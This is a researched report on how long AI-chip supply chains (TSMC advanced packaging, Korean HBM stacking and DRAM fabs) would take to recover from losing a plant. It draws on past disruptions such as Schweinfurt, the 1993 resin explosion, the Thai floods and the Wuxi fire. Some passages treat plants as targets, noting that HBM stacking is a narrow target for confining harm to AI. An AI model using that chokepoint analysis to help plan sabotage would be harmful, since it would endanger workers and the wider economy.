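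DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use one version of EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google to use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU in the first half of 2028. Intel, which sells EMIB, said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets and that the company was preparing for customers' 2027 production. EMIB-T is still unproven in large volumes.

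Wei has welcomed the competition, because customers who package elsewhere can still buy more of TSMC's wafers. In October he hinted that TSMC would help if Intel could not deliver enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. He also said he did not believe anyone else could make five-reticle packages in real production. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Intel's dates suggest that it will take time to catch up. To move dies designed for CoWoS to Intel, a customer has to redesign the package, and often the pattern of connections on the die, and then test the result. EMIB is therefore more useful for the next generation of accelerators than for replacing lost packages of the current one.

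TSMC also plans to package chips in Arizona. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion for fabs and packaging plants there, but gave no firm schedule. Three months later it was still evaluating U.S. packaging capacity and discussing specifications with customers, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*.

Amkor is further along. It broke ground on a $7 billion campus near Phoenix in October 2025 and planned to begin production there in early 2028. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to make silicon interposers for TSMC in the United States, with output rising from the first half of 2028, but the interposers would still have to be assembled into packages.

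| Packager | Location | CoWoS-like capacity | Opening | What it cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE and SPIL | Mainly Taiwan | 45,000 wafers a month by end of 2027 | Already operating | Replace more than a fraction of TSMC's accelerator work |
| Amkor | South Korea and other Asian sites; Arizona planned | 20,000 wafers a month by end of 2027 | Asia already operating; Arizona early 2028 | Package accelerators in the United States |
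| Intel (EMIB) | United States and Malaysia | No public figure in wafers | Already operating; large outside accelerators from 2027 | Take CoWoS designs without a redesign |
| TSMC Arizona | Arizona | None announced | No firm date | Package anything |

### Why dies from Arizona go to Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer wafers, including wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell. The finished dies have had to go to Taiwan for packaging because no plant in the United States could do CoWoS in volume. TSMC built its American fabs first and kept packaging in Taiwan, where it already had the lines and engineers.

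Wafers are light and very valuable, so in normal times flying them across the Pacific for packaging adds little to the cost of an accelerator and only days to a process that takes months. But if packaging in Taiwan stops, wafer production in Arizona will give American companies few finished accelerators. This dependence may grow before it shrinks, because TSMC's second Arizona fab should start making 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, before Amkor's campus opens.

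### What could slow a rebuild

The supply of tools is the first limit on rebuilding. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Tom's Hardware puts the wait at up to eight months, up from three to six. If TSMC lost all its lines and the tools it was about to install, it might wait most of a year to start the first replacement line, and would regain its old capacity after about two and a half years. It could ask toolmakers to divert machines meant for ASE or Amkor, but those companies would then expand more slowly when their customers needed them most.

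Substrates have been scarce too. The core of a large substrate contains glass cloth that expands very little when heated, which keeps the package flat. One Japanese company, Nitto Boseki, makes most of this cloth. It could not keep up with orders in 2025 and planned to add capacity from 2027. Another Japanese company, Ajinomoto, supplies nearly all of the insulating film that goes between the substrate's wiring layers. Large accelerators need bigger substrates with more layers, so each one uses more of both materials.

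The substrate shortage limits growth more than it would limit recovery. Idle packaging lines don't use substrates, so suppliers could build up stock while TSMC repaired the lines. The shortage would be a bigger problem for customers trying to switch to Intel, because Intel's EMIB packaging needs a different, more complicated substrate with bridges inside it.

Trained staff may matter more. Since 2023, TSMC has added lines next to working ones, where new crews could learn from experienced staff. TSMC says it has cut the time from development to volume production by 30% for CoWoS. If it lost many engineers along with the lines, it would rebuild more slowly than it has recently expanded, and money would not help much in the first year.

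Qualification would add more time. The line must first produce consistent samples for testing. One standard reliability test runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and others repeatedly heat and cool the packages. If a package fails, engineers may have to adjust the process. It is reasonable to allow a few months for a copy of an existing TSMC line and several quarters for a new package design at another company.

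While the lines were down, TSMC could keep making and storing processor dies, and memory makers could do the same with HBM. Once packaging restarted, TSMC could package the stored parts and recover some of the lost output, but only if it had more packaging capacity than before the stoppage, since ordinary production would fill its earlier capacity.

TSMC has no such margin now. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and NOWnews reports that demand still exceeded supply in October. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a consultancy's note published in techsoda, argues that the main bottleneck had already moved to HBM in the first half of 2026. It relies on a projection that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, which TrendForce also relayed. TSMC's later statements are better evidence than this projection,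 and they indicate that packaging is still short, although HBM could be too. If memory becomes the tighter limit, TSMC will have some spare packaging capacity, and losing a few lines will do less harm.

Packaging probably recovers fastest, but only when nothing else is lost, and most of the fabs that supply the lines are also in Taiwan. If a fire closed one packaging plant, the fabs would keep running and production could continue elsewhere, since TSMC has 11 advanced packaging facilities on the island. A war or blockade would probably stop the fabs as well. TSMC can rebuild packaging in two years, but there might be few dies to package for three to five.

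### The earthquake of April 2024

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast, on April 3, 2024. TSMC's main fabs are on the other side of the island, where the shaking was much weaker. The company evacuated some of them as a precaution. Two weeks later it told investors that more than 70% of its tools were running again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production by the end of June. It later put its losses at about NT$3 billion after insurance, or just under $100 million.

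A magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it struck much closer to the company's southern fabs. Damage evidently depends more on distance and local shaking than on magnitude.

In the April 2024 earthquake, the fabs kept their power and had no structural damage, and TSMC found no damage to its most important tools, including every EUV scanner. Engineers spent the three days checking and restarting machines that still worked. If a plant were destroyed, TSMC would have to order new machines, repair or replace the clean rooms, and qualify the lines again. TSMC also reported on its fabs as a whole, with no separate figure for packaging. The three-day recovery is a fair guide to how long a precautionary evacuation might stop production, but not to how long TSMC would need to replace a packaging line.

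## The high-bandwidth memory plants in Korea

TSMC can't finish an accelerator without HBM, and South Korean plants make most of it. The harm from losing a plant depends on what it does. If a memory maker lost the lines that stack the dies, its fabs could keep making DRAM while it rebuilt them, and the damage would fall mostly on AI. If it lost the fabs, makers of phones, computers and servers would also lose memory.

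### From DRAM wafer to memory stack

A DRAM die stores each bit as a small electric charge. Fabs print the storage cells on wafers much as they print processors, and the newest DRAM needs EUV scanners for some layers. Dies for HBM are larger than ordinary DRAM dies because they need room for vertical connections and many more data lines.

To make the vertical connections, machines etch thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. The holes go only a small part of the way through the wafer, which is about 775 micrometers thick, so another machine grinds down the back until the copper shows. The remaining silicon is thinner than a human hair. A finished HBM4 stack, with 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, is no taller than a single wafer was before grinding.

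The base die passes data between the DRAM above it and the processor beside it. Memory makers used to produce it with their own DRAM processes. For HBM4, SK Hynix buys base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes them in its own logic fab. A stoppage at TSMC could therefore delay SK Hynix's memory as well as Nvidia's processors.

SK Hynix stacks the dies, melts the solder bumps between them and fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies and press each one down with heat. In HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, a stack of twelve dies holds 36 gigabytes and can move about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

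One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so if each layer succeeded 97% of the time, only 69% of 12-die stacks would work (0.97¹²). At 89% per layer, only a quarter would. The real process tolerates more defects than this calculation suggests, because makers test the dies before stacking and can replace some faulty cells with spares. Reuters's sources put SK Hynix's HBM3E yield at about 70% and that of the Chinese memory maker CXMT at 20 to 30%, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* in The Standard.

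The accelerator's designer then has to approve the memory for use with its processor. Nvidia required HBM4 to carry 10 gigabits a second over each connection, and Samsung's reached 11, according to Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*. Samsung began volume shipments in February 2026.

SK Hynix had more trouble. The company says it had a mass-production system for HBM4 in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix 2026 Outlook* (2026). But problems with the timing of data signals delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce analysis cited in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). SK Hynix therefore took at least nine months to go from declaring a production system to supplying HBM4 in volume. Approval accounts for only part of that time, because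 Nvidia also changed the schedule for Rubin, the accelerator that uses HBM4. A rebuilt line making a design that Nvidia had already approved should need less time.

### Who makes HBM, and where

SK Hynix took 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron took 21% each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). In the second quarter SK Hynix fell to 50% and Samsung rose to 33%, while Micron had 18%. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on export statistics for the Korean regions where the companies make HBM, so the ranking is less certain than one based on the companies' own accounts.

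These changes affect the companies more than Korea's share. Together the two Korean firms had 79% of HBM revenue in the first quarter and about 82% in the second. Both make and stack the DRAM for their HBM mainly in Korea, so those percentages are a fair estimate of Korea's share of production, apart from the base dies that come from Taiwan.

For DRAM as a whole, a company's revenue share is a less reliable guide to where the chips are made. Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21% and CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). SK Hynix makes a good deal of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, China, so Korea's share of DRAM production is below Samsung and SK Hynix's combined 67%.

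Micron is an American company, but it makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan and stacks HBM in Taiwan. *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* (김, 2026) reports that Micron's new Taiwanese fab should begin shipping in mid-2027, about half a year earlier than planned, and that a packaging plant in Singapore should add HBM capacity in the first half of that year. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said all three memory makers had qualified for HBM4. If the Korean plants stopped, Micron would have an approved product to sell, but it would need more than five times its second-quarter output to replace them.

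No one assembles HBM in the United States yet. SK Hynix broke ground on a $4 billion plant in Indiana in August 2026 and plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2029. That is about a year later than it first intended, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US*. The plant will only stack and test memory, using DRAM wafers shipped from Korea, so it would be of little help if the Korean fabs stopped.

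| Country | HBM work now | Next planned addition |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | DRAM wafers and stacking for SK Hynix and Samsung; Samsung's base dies | SK Hynix packaging plant, end of 2027; Samsung fab, 2028 |
| Taiwan | DRAM wafers and stacking for Micron; base dies for SK Hynix | Micron fab, mid-2027 |
| Japan | DRAM wafers for Micron | Micron HBM plant, reportedly around 2028 |
| Singapore | No large-scale stacking | Micron packaging plant, first half of 2027 |
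| United States | No assembly | SK Hynix stacking plant, third quarter of 2029 |

### If only the stacking stops

In January 2026 SK Hynix announced a 19 trillion won ($12.9 billion) packaging plant in the Korean city of Cheongju. It planned to start construction in April and finish at the end of 2027 (Park 2026, *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead*), which allows about 20 months for the building. In Indiana, the company allows two years from the start of main construction to a finished clean room, and another 9 to 12 months before mass production.

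On similar schedules, replacing a destroyed stacking plant in Korea would take about two and a half to three years. A memory maker could save time by installing the machines in an existing clean room. According to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), the big manufacturers are already converting plants that made NAND, the flash memory used for storage, to support HBM production. The memory maker would still have to wait for the stacking machines and for engineers who can raise the yield.

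Meanwhile, the DRAM fabs could keep running and store HBM dies until stacking resumed, although a long stoppage might leave them with dies for a generation that customers no longer wanted. They could also switch to other memory, as SK Hynix did in 2026. TrendForce found that the company had moved some HBM capacity to DRAM for servers and low-power devices while it waited for approval.

AI developers would bear almost the whole loss of HBM, since accelerators use more than 90% of it. Makers of computers and phones might even benefit, because every wafer that a fab moved from HBM to ordinary DRAM would ease their shortage. Stacking would therefore be a much narrower target than DRAM production for an attacker who wanted to confine the harm to AI.

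### Replacing a DRAM fab

M15X, which SK Hynix built beside an existing fab in Cheongju, is the best recent measure of how long a DRAM fab takes to build. The company announced in April 2024 that construction would begin at the end of that month. It already had a site and a design, because it had paused earlier plans for the fab during a slump in the memory market.

| Stage of M15X | Date | Months from start of construction |
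|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | End of April 2024 | 0 |
| First production tools go in | October 2025 | About 17 |
| First output | February to May 2026 | 22 to 25 |
| Full capacity | End of 2026, as forecast in October | About 32 |

The date of first output is uncertain. Park reported in January that mass production would begin by February. The same month, TrendForce relayed a *Business Korea* report that SK Hynix would finish the first clean room and begin pilot operations in May. In January SK Hynix expected to reach full capacity in mid-2027, but in October it told investors it would do so by the end of 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

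If a company lost a fab like this and began rebuilding the next day at the same pace, it would make nothing for 22 to 25 months and then take another 7 to 10 months to recover. Assuming a steady recovery, it would lose about 27 to 28 months of normal output. This estimate excludes the time needed to clear the site, settle insurance and order tools, and assumes that the rest of the company is in working order, with experienced staff in the fab next door.

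A single fab of this size might therefore be back in production sooner than a stacking plant rebuilt from the ground up. But M15X is small by industry standards, with a full output of around 50,000 wafers a month, according to Park. Samsung makes roughly 650,000 to 700,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Its HBM alone used about 170,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026, and Lee reported a target of 250,000 by the end of the year. To replace the fab space for 170,000 wafers a month, Samsung would have to build more than three plants the size of M15X at the same time.

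Larger fabs take at least as long. In November 2025, Samsung broke ground on its next one, a 60 trillion won ($41.5 billion) plant in Pyeongtaek that it plans to start operating in 2028. Counterpoint doesn't expect the industry's main new fabs to begin production until 2028, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

A company rebuilding several fabs would also compete with other chipmakers for tools. SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment from ASML by the end of 2027 (Garg, 2026, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*). ASML already has more orders than it can fill. It might give a damaged fab priority, but another chipmaker would then have to wait. To resume production, the fabs would also need imported gases such as helium.

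### How much stock is there?

A sudden loss of output does more harm during a memory shortage because manufacturers are already shipping almost everything they make. In November 2025, TrendForce found that DRAM suppliers had nearly used up their stocks, according to ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성* (2025). A few months later, it was less clear that HBM was short. TrendForce's February 2026 analysis reported that inventory had built up because delays to new accelerators had slowed demand, so some buyers probably had spare stock at that time.

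SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could supply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029. That second claim is weaker than it sounds, because long-term contracts cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the demand includes volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix also has an interest in persuading customers to sign early.

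Neither the memory makers nor TSMC publishes how many finished stacks it holds, so any estimate of the buffer is partly a guess. Stock is unlikely to exceed a month or two of normal output when buyers are taking everything they can get. Accelerators that Nvidia has finished and memory in packages that TSMC is still assembling would add to the buffer, but the total would still be far short of the two years or more that a new fab would take.

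Manufacturers could supply more accelerators from the same number of DRAM dies by making shorter stacks. Twenty-four dies make two stacks of 12 or three stacks of eight. If accelerator designers accepted eight-die stacks, memory manufacturers could lose a third of their DRAM dies and still supply the same number of accelerators, each with a third less memory. This would require an approved eight-die design and 50% more base dies for the same quantity of DRAM. Each accelerator would also be less useful for the largest models.

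SK Hynix told investors that some buyers had already asked for fewer layers because they wanted more stacks from the same amount of DRAM. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that the company expects larger dies in HBM4E, the next generation, to make up for much of the lost capacity per stack. After a stoppage, however, buyers who had already moved to shorter stacks could not make the same saving again.

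### Converting ordinary DRAM lines

Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM and standard DRAM come from the same production lines. If a fab that made HBM dies closed, other fabs could therefore replace part of the lost output by making less standard DRAM.

They would have to give up a lot of it. Micron has told investors that HBM3E needs about three times as much wafer area as standard DRAM to produce the same number of bits. The dies are larger, and manufacturers lose good dies when a stack fails. In bits, then:

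ordinary DRAM given up ≈ 3 × HBM gained

Samsung used about a quarter of its DRAM wafers for HBM at the start of 2026. Because HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, those wafers produced only about a tenth of its DRAM bits. If Samsung lost that capacity and replaced all of it from its remaining lines, it would have to convert a third of them, and its output of ordinary DRAM would fall by a third.

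A fab that makes ordinary DRAM couldn't switch to HBM immediately. The newest HBM needs recent generations of DRAM, which an older line may not have the machines to make. A converted fab also needs equipment to etch and fill the vertical holes, and someone needs the capacity to stack the extra dies. Industry estimates from 2024 put the time from starting a DRAM wafer to finishing an HBM stack at more than six months. Conversion would therefore give accelerator makers no extra HBM in the first six months, though knowing it was coming would help them decide how quickly to use up their stocks.

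Samsung's expansion plan for 2026 gives a rough measure of the pace after that. Samsung aimed to raise its monthly HBM capacity by 80,000 wafers in a year, or by nearly 7,000 each month. At that pace it would need seven or eight months to replace the output of M15X, and about two years to replace all of its own HBM output at the start of the year. Part of the planned growth comes from new lines, so converting existing lines alone might be slower. In an emergency, Samsung might move faster than it does when it also has to protect its other customers.

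Those customers would resist. In the second quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply while HBM prices were lower than a year before, according to Herald Business, so memory makers had less reason to favor HBM than in earlier years. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but revenue from ordinary DRAM grew even faster. AI buyers would have to pay enough to reverse that incentive, and long contracts would already commit some of the lines they wanted to other buyers.

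AI data centers need ordinary DRAM too. ITHome reports that each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of it, almost three times as much as in the previous generation. A memory maker that converted too many lines from DRAM to HBM could leave AI servers with enough HBM for their accelerators but too little DRAM.

Even without a stoppage, the move toward HBM has already made ordinary electronics more expensive. Memory used to account for about 20% of the cost of making a cheap smartphone, and in April Digital Today (2026) relayed a forecast that it would approach 40% by the middle of the year. In India, the prices of more than 80 phone models rose by an average of 15%. Converting more lines to HBM after a loss would add to these costs, but without conversion, AI buyers would bear more of the loss.

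### Why memory's high cost does not make it the slowest part to replace

Memory's share of accelerator component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, as spending grew. Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The 63% figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the costs of memory and the other parts lie at opposite ends of their likely ranges.

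The share rises when designers put more memory into each accelerator, but also when memory becomes more expensive. If HBM doubled in price and nothing else changed, its share would rise from 63 to 77%, but SK Hynix would need just as long to build another M15X. A fall in memory prices would make HBM look less important without giving buyers another supplier.

Cost helps in judging how much buyers might pay to outbid other users for memory. When HBM makes up most of an accelerator's component cost, even a moderate rise in HBM prices adds a lot to the cost of the accelerator. But companies that earn far more from an accelerator than its parts cost may still pay.

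### China after the controls of December 2024

On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls that stopped Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling advanced HBM to China. The controls apply to the Korean companies because their plants use American technology. China's experience since then is the closest thing to a real test of what happens when a large AI industry loses its HBM suppliers.

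Chinese companies had expected the controls. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM, mostly an older generation called HBM2E. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to China that December, enough for about 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

No Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). More than two years earlier, in August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a more hopeful DIGITIMES report that CXMT had started making HBM2, although the share of chips that worked was unknown.

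CXMT has sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and HBM3E samples to several Chinese accelerator designers, and it plans limited HBM3E production by the end of 2026. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. At a yield of 25%, it would have to start nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix for each working one. CXMT also makes DRAM without EUV scanners, so the finest layers take more steps.

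The Korean companies began making HBM3E commercially in 2024, about two years before CXMT's first limited run, but people familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The three-to-five-year estimate seems more realistic for large-scale supply, since a first run at a low yield is far below SK Hynix's output.

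CXMT has three fabs, each able to make around 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, and its total capacity could eventually pass 600,000 a month with the plants it is building or planning. Stacking and yield are therefore likely to limit its HBM output more than its supply of ordinary DRAM wafers. It is building a packaging plant in Shanghai for at least ¥17.1 billion ($2.5 billion), due by the end of 2026.

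In March 2026 Huawei launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei says it designed the memory itself but hasn't disclosed who makes it. The card shows that Huawei has a source of HBM, but not how many stacks that source can deliver or whether they all come from China. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but no one has confirmed any production there.

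Prices suggest that supply is still short. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%, as the cost of memory made it harder to increase production. Reuters's sources also said that Chinese chipmakers were seeking HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

The controls have therefore held back China's accelerator production without stopping it. They left the Korean plants running, so American developers could still buy HBM and some Chinese buyers could apparently get it unofficially. Physical damage that closed the plants would leave far fewer stacks for anyone to buy.

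The effect on China would depend on which plants closed. If Korean stacking stopped, China would lose little legal HBM supply, because it no longer has much. But Chinese companies still buy ordinary Korean DRAM, which they would lose if the Korean fabs closed. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking long-term server memory contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2026, and some wanted terms until 2035. CXMT could replace some of the lost supply, but it has only 9% of the DRAM market, and phone and computer makers would compete for the same chips.

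## Four earlier losses of a concentrated supplier

Four past losses give evidence of how customers cope while a company replaces a plant, whereas construction schedules show only how long the replacement takes. The losses were Germany's ball bearings in 1943, a resin for chip packages in 1993, hard drives in 2011 and ordinary DRAM in 2013. In each case, one plant or a few made a large part of the supply.

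### The argument that chip progress is fragile

In the online essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen uses events like these to argue that progress in chips is fragile. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Branwen is interested in it because one proposed route to advanced AI, copying a human brain in software, would need enormous computing power. Slower hardware progress would delay that route more than one that relied on better algorithms.

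Branwen begins by noting that fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing when he wrote. The cost of a new fab had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. About 20 companies had made 130-nanometer chips, but only five made 22-nanometer chips. He expects this concentration to last because a fab makes chips better and at lower cost as its volume grows. Spreading production across many small plants would therefore make chips more expensive and would itself slow progress.

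Branwen also cites accidents, including a momentary stoppage at a Toshiba flash-memory plant in 2010. The plant returned to full operation in two days, but the stoppage reportedly cut its output for the quarter by 20% and the world's by 7.5%, probably because it ruined wafers already in production. His other examples are the 1993 resin shortage and the 2011 floods. He concludes that a state or group of states could slow Moore's law, though he says he can't make the case that any of them should.

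"Progress" can mean the number of chips that reach customers this year, or the pace at which chips get better and cheaper. Losing a plant temporarily reduces the number of chips. Branwen's conclusion also requires a lasting effect on the pace, which is much harder to show.

### Ball bearings in wartime Germany

Tanks, aircraft, trucks and machine tools need bearings for their parts to turn smoothly. In 1943 American and British planners picked out the German bearing industry as a bottleneck whose destruction might shorten the war, according to Correll, a writer on air-force history. Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's bombers, strongly opposed attacking it because the RAF had decided early in the war that it couldn't reliably hit individual targets.

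The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) used captured factory records and interviews with German officials to assess what the bombing had achieved. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. After the first American raid, on August 17, 1943, September production there fell to 35% of its pre-raid level, so Germany lost about a third of its total output that month. A second raid on October 14 again damaged the plants severely, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

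The German government put one official in charge of the bearing industry and gave him first claim on workers and materials. Manufacturers drew on large stocks of bearings and redesigned equipment to use other types. The industry also dispersed its production, which was easier because the raids had damaged the machines much less than the buildings. Further attacks followed, but by the autumn of 1944 production had returned to its old level.

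The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of its directors, later called them "sadly useless" in an essay in Outlook India. Part of the explanation is that Germany had a lot of spare capacity, since many factories still worked a single shift and had machines they weren't fully using.

Germany could also import bearings from Sweden. The Swedish company SKF made them there and also owned some of the Schweinfurt plants. Because Sweden was neutral, the Allies could not lawfully attack its factories, so they used money and pressure. They bought Swedish bearings, partly to keep Germany from getting them. In 1944 American negotiators offered SKF new orders and threatened to blacklist it, and its shipments to Germany had ended by October. That was more than a year after the first raid, and the German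 plants had recovered by then. How much the Swedish bearings had helped Germany in the meantime is disputed.

### Resin for chip packages

On July 4, 1993, an explosion stopped a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made an epoxy resin that chipmakers used for the plastic housings of memory and other chips. The explosion was apparently an accident. *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, an entry in a Japanese database of industrial failures, traces it to a contaminated solvent that overheated. The Chicago Tribune's *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic* had reported that Japanese police were investigating possible arson.

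Accounts differ on how much of the world's supply was lost. The day after the explosion, the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) put it at more than half, and a month later the trade publication Tech Monitor put it at 60%. In 2013 the memory analyst Jim Handy wrote in StorageNewsletter that it was over 90%. About 60% is the better figure, because Handy was writing 20 years later and described the resin as an adhesive for attaching chips to their packages, which doesn't match the reports from 1993.

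Memory prices rose within weeks. Small buyers on the spot market, where companies buy chips for immediate delivery, went from paying $39 a megabyte to $89, according to the Tribune. Large companies also paid more on the spot market, but they bought most of their memory through long-term contracts. Tech Monitor called the shortage artificial, because other resin makers were running well below capacity and the big manufacturers held plenty of stock.

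By August Sumitomo had arranged to buy the equivalent of more than half its usual output from other Japanese producers, and companies in Japan and Taiwan were raising production. But Dow Chemical, which had closed its American resin plant in 1991 because it lost money, would restart it only if Sumitomo agreed to buy five years' output. Dow feared that Sumitomo would soon recover and drive it out of the business again. Other companies may likewise hesitate to build replacements for a lost chip supplier if they expect it to return.

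Sumitomo was producing again by the end of November, less than five months after the explosion. If the world lost 60% of its supply for five months, it lost three months of normal output. If substitutes replaced half of that, the remaining gap would be about a month and a half. Most companies had one or two months of resin in stock, which could roughly cover the gap with little to spare. Hitachi expected to run low after October, and Tech Monitor relayed a chemicals analyst's forecast of possible shortages in November, December and January.

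The reopening averted the shortage, according to an industry announcement in the Los Angeles Times. Electronics were little affected because the restart was fairly quick, according to the failure database. The chip industry expected its worldwide sales to grow by 29% that year, although some of that growth came from higher memory prices.

Memory remained scarce until the end of 1995, and Branwen suggests that the explosion had lasting effects on prices. But Handy says other causes prolonged the shortage and that the industry had found plenty of alternative resins within a week. The price of a DRAM chip rose from $10.85 in early 1993, before the explosion, to $12.73 in early 1995, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) attributed the increase to a stronger yen and to software that needed more memory. The explosion probably brought on a shortage that was already developing, but it is hard to see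 how a resin plant that had reopened in 1993 could have kept memory scarce for two more years.

### Hard drives after the Thai floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a center of hard-drive production that had about a quarter of world capacity, according to Branwen. Western Digital, one of the two largest makers, restarted a flooded plant in December, but others would not reopen until March 2012. Shipments did not return to their pre-flood volume until September 2012.

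If a quarter of world output disappeared at once and came back at a steady pace over those 11 months, the industry lost about six weeks of production. Drive makers outside the flooded area evidently couldn't fill the gap, or shipments would have recovered much sooner.

Prices took even longer to recover. Backblaze, an online backup company whose figures Branwen quotes, paid about four cents per gigabyte in September 2011. Its cost rose to as much as six cents and did not return to four until September 2013. At six cents, a fixed budget bought a third less storage. Industry observers had expected a recovery within three months to a year.

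Branwen also measures the setback against Kryder's law, which he takes to mean that the price of storage halves every 12 months. In March 2011 he bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51, so he expected to get three terabytes for about $50 a year later. Instead, the cheapest drive he could find held two terabytes and cost $120. That was more than three and a half times the price per terabyte he had expected, or nearly two years of lost progress at the pace he assumed.

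Backblaze's figures also suggest a two-year delay, since its cost was the same at the end of that period as at the start. But they don't show how much of the delay the floods caused. Seagate and Western Digital were absorbing large acquisitions at the time, and Backblaze wondered whether these, or the shift from PCs to tablets, had also slowed the fall in prices.

Branwen's rule that costs halve every year was probably too optimistic a baseline. Backblaze's costs fell by only 45% in the two years to January 2011, before the floods, whereas halving every year would have cut them by 75%. They fell by just 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, long after the factories had recovered. The floods made drives scarce and expensive for a time, but they don't explain the slower progress of later years.

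### The Wuxi memory fire

The closest precedent for losing a Korean memory fab is the fire of September 4, 2013, at SK Hynix's site in Wuxi, China. The site made about half of the company's DRAM and almost one sixth of the world's, as Wang reported in *China fire rattles world chip supply chain* (2013). Evertiq relayed a forecast that a halt in production would affect shipments of nearly 11 million notebooks and 10 million smartphones within a month.

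There were two fabs at Wuxi, and SK Hynix reopened one of them within days, according to Handy's *SK hynix Revises Outlook on Fire Damage*. The other took months to recover. TrendForce's Kuo (2013), in *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January*, describes a month-long stop that reduced world DRAM supply by 10% in a single month. He gives these figures for the recovery:

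| Month | Wuxi capacity, in wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Before the fire | 130,000 |
| October 2013 | 30,000 |
| November 2013 | 70,000 |
| December 2013 (target) | 100,000 |
| January 2014 (expected) | 130,000 |

If September is counted as a complete loss, Wuxi lost about 320,000 wafers, or two and a half months of normal output. That estimate is probably a little high, since one fab reopened so soon. Output of finished chips also lagged behind capacity. Kuo expected output to return to normal in early March, six months after the fire. In April, SK hynix (2014) confirmed that Wuxi had fully recovered.

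SK Hynix sent in hundreds of specialists, who worked around the clock to decontaminate the clean room. It moved machines from one of its Korean fabs to Wuxi and arranged for new ones to be installed in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. It also switched some Korean lines from flash memory to DRAM to protect its DRAM customers. The flash production it gave up was less profitable, since the flash market was weak by early 2014.

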